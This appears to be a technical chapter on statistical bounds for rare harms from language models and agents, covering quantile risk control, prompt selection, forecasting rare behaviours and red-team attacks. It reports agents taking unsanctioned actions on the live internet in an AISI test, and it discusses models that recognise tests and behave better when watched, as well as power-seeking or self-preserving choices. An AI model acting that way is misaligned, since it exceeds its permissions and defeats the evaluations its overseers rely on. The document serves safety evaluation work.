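The robot procedure applies to language models with few changes. A run is one prompt and the model's response or, for a software agent that browses the web and writes code, one complete task. The operating distribution is the mix of requests that users send. The cost is a harm score, usually between 0 and 1, so the tester knows in advance that M = 1. Both the request and the response vary from run to run. Most chatbots choose each word partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal in one run and a harmful answer in another.

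The bounds on VaR, CVaR and failure rates apply unchanged to language models and software agents because they depend only on the cost of each test run. A bound on VaR at α = δ = 0.05 takes 59 independent runs, regardless of the model's size. Testing is easier than with robots in one respect, since every conversation can start from the same state and a tester can run thousands at once.

The assumptions are harder to meet for language models and software agents. There is no agreed distribution of use, because requests depend on who uses the model and what they have heard it can do. Testers can measure how close a robot came to a person, but a harm score is a judgement, usually made by another language model. Some users also search for requests that make the model fail, so their requests are not random draws.

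### Quantile risk control

Distribution-free CVaR bounds reached language models by way of image classifiers. Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, wanted to choose a setting for a finished model, such as the score above which it reports that an object is in a photograph. Their procedure has four steps:

1. For each of m candidate settings, compute the costs on n test items and sort them.
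2. For the i-th smallest cost, find a lower limit bᵢ on the true probability of a cost that low or lower. All n limits must hold together with probability at least 1 − δ/m.
3. Build the most pessimistic distribution that these limits allow, with the leftover probability at M.
4. Compute its CVaR, and choose the setting for which this is lowest.

The DKW bound on CVaR follows the same steps with bᵢ = i/n − g. It uses the same gap g everywhere, which makes it looser than necessary in the tail. Snell and colleagues instead use the Berk–Jones statistic from 1979. For continuous losses, the true probability of a loss at or below the i-th smallest observed loss follows a beta distribution with parameters i and n − i + 1. The Berk–Jones method sets each bᵢ at the same low percentile of its own beta distribution, which makes the margin narrow in the tail. A truncated version leaves out the low losses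 and applies the whole error rate to the tail.

The main test used photographs of everyday scenes, with a loss that combined missed objects and false detections. The table gives the CVaR of the worst 10% of photographs, averaged over 1,000 trials.

| Band | Guaranteed CVaR | Observed CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Same gap everywhere | 0.971 | 0.228 |
| Berk–Jones | 0.453 | 0.208 |
| Truncated Berk–Jones | 0.419 | 0.207 |

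The narrower band more than halved the upper bound on risk that the tester can guarantee, but it barely changed the result of choosing a setting. Snell and colleagues also applied the method to a BERT language model that labels the emotions in a piece of text, and the truncated band again gave the lowest bound.

### Choosing a prompt

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) selects a prompt instead of a threshold. A company that deploys a chatbot usually puts its own instructions, the prompt, before every user's message, and it might choose among several versions by their average score. The method instead computes an upper bound on a chosen risk measure for each version and keeps those whose bound is below a limit. The company can then pick the most helpful of these using the same data, because the bounds hold for all of them at once.

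In the main experiment, an 11-billion-parameter model answered 3,500 user queries under each of 20 prompts. One program scored the answers for toxicity and another for helpfulness. At least 92.5% of answers had to have a toxicity of at most 0.05, with 95% confidence. In the notation used for robots, this requires VaR at α = 0.075 to be at most 0.05. Corrected for 20 prompts, the binomial rule would pass a prompt only if at most about 6.3% of its answers exceeded the toxicity limit.

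The most helpful prompt violated the requirement on new queries, while the prompt that the method chose met it. The two prompts were so similar that reading them would not have shown which was safer. One asked the chatbot to be accurate, wise and friendly, and the other asked it to be positive and kind.

Zollo and colleagues present their method as protection against the worst outcomes, and it can bound CVaR. But their main experiments bound the mean error of generated code, the VaR and median of toxicity, and an inequality index for medical summaries. Under a VaR limit at α = 0.075, a service that gives a million answers a day could give 75,000 with any level of toxicity.

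They also tried to extend a bound to hostile users. They had 40,000 scored answers to ordinary queries and 38,961 unscored queries from a red team, people paid to provoke harmful answers. A classifier estimated how much more common each kind of query was in the red-team set. The method then kept each ordinary query with a probability proportional to that ratio and added a margin for errors in the estimate. The resulting bound on median toxicity was 0.0154, about 19 times the true value of 0.00083. A bound that ignored the difference between the two sets of queries was slightly too low, at 0.00078. The corrected bound held, but it covers only the median, so it doesn't limit how toxic the worse half of the answers can be. It also can't cover an attack unlike any query in the scored set, because the method would have no similar queries to keep.

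*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) criticises the method and proposes a replacement. It argues that bounding the whole distribution first often overestimates the risk, so the chosen settings are more cautious than they need to be. The photograph results fit this criticism, since even the best guarantee was twice the observed CVaR. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) changes the model instead of the prompt. It trains a single model that takes the desired CVaR level as an input, whereas an earlier method, RA-RLHF, trained a model to improve its worst responses at one fixed level. The finished model's risk still has to be bounded after either kind of training.

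### Forecasting from a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

The larger obstacle is scale. If a model gives a seriously harmful answer once in a million requests, a service with a million requests a day has a 63% chance of giving at least one each day. Such rare answers barely affect the CVaR at α = 0.05, and bounding their rate at one in a million takes about three million runs with no such answer.

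Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate instead. A single answer is either harmful or not, but each query has an *elicitation probability* p, the chance that a random answer to it is harmful. This probability contains information even when the tester never sees a harmful answer. The method works as follows:

1. Measure p for each of several hundred test queries.
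2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries with a higher score) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives the highest p to expect among n queries.

(The printed formula for the last step reverses the sign of b, so anyone reusing it should solve the line again.)

On a straight line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the top 1% of 1,000 test queries starts at p = 0.000001 and the top 0.1% at p = 0.0001. The factor is then 2/3, and the forecast continues like this:

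| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.002 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 0.017 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 (forecast) |

The straight line corresponds to an exponential tail, the case ξ = 0 of the generalised Pareto distribution. Part of the reason to expect that shape is an analogy with how a model's error falls during training. Robot and traffic examples show how much an extrapolation can change when ξ differs slightly from its assumed value.

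### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. They scored each query by the probability that Claude models from 2024 would respond with one particular harmful sentence, which a program can calculate without sampling any answers.

Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability. Across all settings, the share was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a typical factor of more than 2,000.

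Underestimating the risk is the dangerous error, and the method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Forecasts from 100 queries were clearly worse than forecasts from 1,000, as expected when ten points determine the line.

In tests closer to real use, the researchers then sampled answers from a smaller Claude model and checked each for a key term. The forecast predicted 75% of the cases in which a later query reached an elicitation probability of 0.5 when no test query had. The researchers also forecast how often system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. The average error for single questions was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. For averages over ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

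The weakest result came from a practical use of the forecasts, which was to predict whether a cheap model or an expensive one would find the more effective attack for the same money. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer.

These forecasts have no error rate δ, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. They also assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. The largest directly sampled set had 100,000 queries, so forecasts for billions of queries are untested. A developer could use a high forecast as a warning, but a low one is weak evidence of safety.

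### Rare answers to a single question

Jones and colleagues relied on a fixed sentence because estimating p by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) begin by showing why p matters. They put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, without trying to get round the safety training, and counted the requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

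| Model | Single most likely answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

One method uses importance sampling to estimate p with fewer samples. It adds a vector to the model's internal activations that makes refusals less likely, samples answers from this altered model, and reweights those answers to match the original model. The estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For harmful requests, the comparison left out every request that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 plain samples, so nobody has checked the estimates for the rarest harms, where the method would be most useful. The method also needs access to the model's weights.

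The most important finding for risk verification is that the harm probability p depends heavily on wording. Another model generated 25 non-adversarial rewordings of each request. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the worst rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's harm probability from about one in eight million to 28%. A bound for one list of test questions may therefore be of little use when people word the same questions differently.

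Angell and colleagues report that estimates from 30% of the reworded requests accurately predicted the worst case among the other 70%. However, they split the rewordings at random, so almost every original request had versions in both groups. The result supports forecasts for new wordings of known requests, but predicting the worst case for requests on new subjects would be a harder test. Repeated answers to a request also don't sample new requests, so 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests count as at most 313 independent draws from the distribution of requests.

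### Ten runs out of 122

Agents are slower and more expensive to test than chatbots, so the number of test runs is small. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, disclosed in August 2026 that agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test (AISI's *Incident Report*). The observed rate is 8.2%, and the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound is 13.5%.

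It is hard to say what this 13.5% refers to. The runs involved seven models, and the report's counts allow a partial breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 13% |
| Five others together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 6.6% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 13.5% |

The combined bound is below the rate observed for Mythos 5, so anyone who relied on it to deploy that model would badly underestimate its risk. It is also too high for the other five models as a group, whose own bound is 6.6%. That group bound doesn't apply to any one of the five, for which the bound would be 28% if each had about nine runs.

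The combined rate depends on how many runs each model got. If all seven had been run equally often and each model's rate had stayed the same, the combined rate would have been about 3.4%. A random mixture can be a valid operating distribution if a company sends its tasks to the seven models in the same proportions as the test runs, but nobody does that here.

The conditions also varied, with two test networks and, in some runs, a faulty prompt that led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, which ordinary customers cannot do. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused material that earlier ones had left online. The number of runs was not fixed in advance either, because an alert ended the test. Separate bounds for each model would account for differences between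 models, but not for these other problems. The counts do show that the behaviour occurs and that it happened more than once with Mythos 5, which is a good reason to run a proper test.

### When the grader is wrong

Every bound on harm scores applies to the scores a grader assigns, which can differ from the actual harm. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that language-model judges make mistakes and could miss harm produced by a capable misaligned system.

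Lenient grading has the same effect as a simulator that understates harm. The shift κ is at most the share of answers that the grader scores below their true harm. A tester can bound this share by having people recheck a random sample, provided their judgements are correct. If none of 299 answers turns out to be worse than its score, κ is at most 1% with 95% confidence. At α = 0.05, allowing for a 1% shift raises the CVaR bound by up to 0.2. This check is practical for the worst 5% of answers, but for harms that occur once in a million answers it would take about three million human judgements.

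Harsh grading errs on the safe side but exaggerates the tail risk. If a model never does harm and the grader wrongly gives 1% of its answers a harm score of 1, the average rises to 0.01 and the CVaR at α = 0.05 rises to 0.2.

Repeated sampling magnifies such errors further. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would wrongly flag at least one answer for 63% of requests after 10,000 samples, which is about the figure for Qwen2.5-7B. But Olmo-3-7B scored only 17.9%, so if the judge's error rate is the same for every answer, it can be at most about two in 100,000. False alarms at that rate can't explain the results for the Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B, though they might explain much of Olmo's.

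A score can also leave out the harm that matters. A cybersecurity test that scored only whether the agent solved its task would have recorded no harm in the ten affected runs.

### When a model recognises a test

A language model's response can depend on any clue in its input, including clues that it is being tested, whereas a robot's brakes work the same way on a test track as on a street with identical conditions. Suppose an agent does harm in 5% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 90% of test tasks and does no harm in those. It then does harm in only 0.5% of test tasks, and has a 74% chance of completing 59 test runs without doing any. If it couldn't recognise test tasks, that chance would be 5%.

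A test can also overstate the risk, because an agent that takes its surroundings for a fictional exercise might do things it would avoid if it thought they were real. AISI says it cannot yet be certain when the agents in its test understood that their actions affected the real world, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. The rate in ordinary use could therefore be lower or higher than the rate measured in the test, even with the same model, tools and instructions.

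General corrections for distribution shift need a limit on κ. If the model behaves differently in all tests than in real use, no test can supply that limit, but records of real use can. A developer could replay real requests, or score a random sample of live conversations and compare the scores with those from the test. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment, which would make the forecasts less vulnerable to shifts. However, any harm found in records of real use has already happened.

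### Random runs or deliberate attacks?

The case for adversarial testing is strong when harm comes from people trying to cause it. Someone seeking instructions for a weapon can reword the request, try again after each refusal and pass on whatever works. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is 63%. A low average rate of harm among ordinary users is then almost irrelevant, and the developer will usually learn more from a few skilled attackers than from a million random conversations.

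Jones and colleagues point out that a search for failures can find one so rare that it would never occur in practice, and can miss a common one by looking in the wrong place or getting stuck. A search also doesn't measure how often failures occur, so a developer can't use it to decide whether a new version is safer than the old one or to estimate how many incidents to expect.

Random runs are better suited to finding harm that nobody intends, such as invented medical facts or an agent that exceeds its instructions. The AISI case is an example, since nobody was trying to provoke the behaviour. At the rate observed for Mythos 5, 13 independent runs would have had a 95% chance of including the behaviour at least once, though someone would have had to look for it in the results.

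A tester can combine the two approaches by treating a whole attack as one run. The tester draws a harmful request at random, gives an automated attacker 1,000 attempts, and records the worst answer as the result of the run. If 59 such attacks all fail, then with 95% confidence the attacker would succeed on at most 5% of requests from that distribution. This guarantee covers only that attacker with 1,000 attempts. An attacker who makes more attempts may succeed far more often, as the jump from 1.6% to 74% for Llama-3.1-8B suggests. Developers should therefore base the number of attempts on what real attackers could manage, and repeat the test when better attacks appear.
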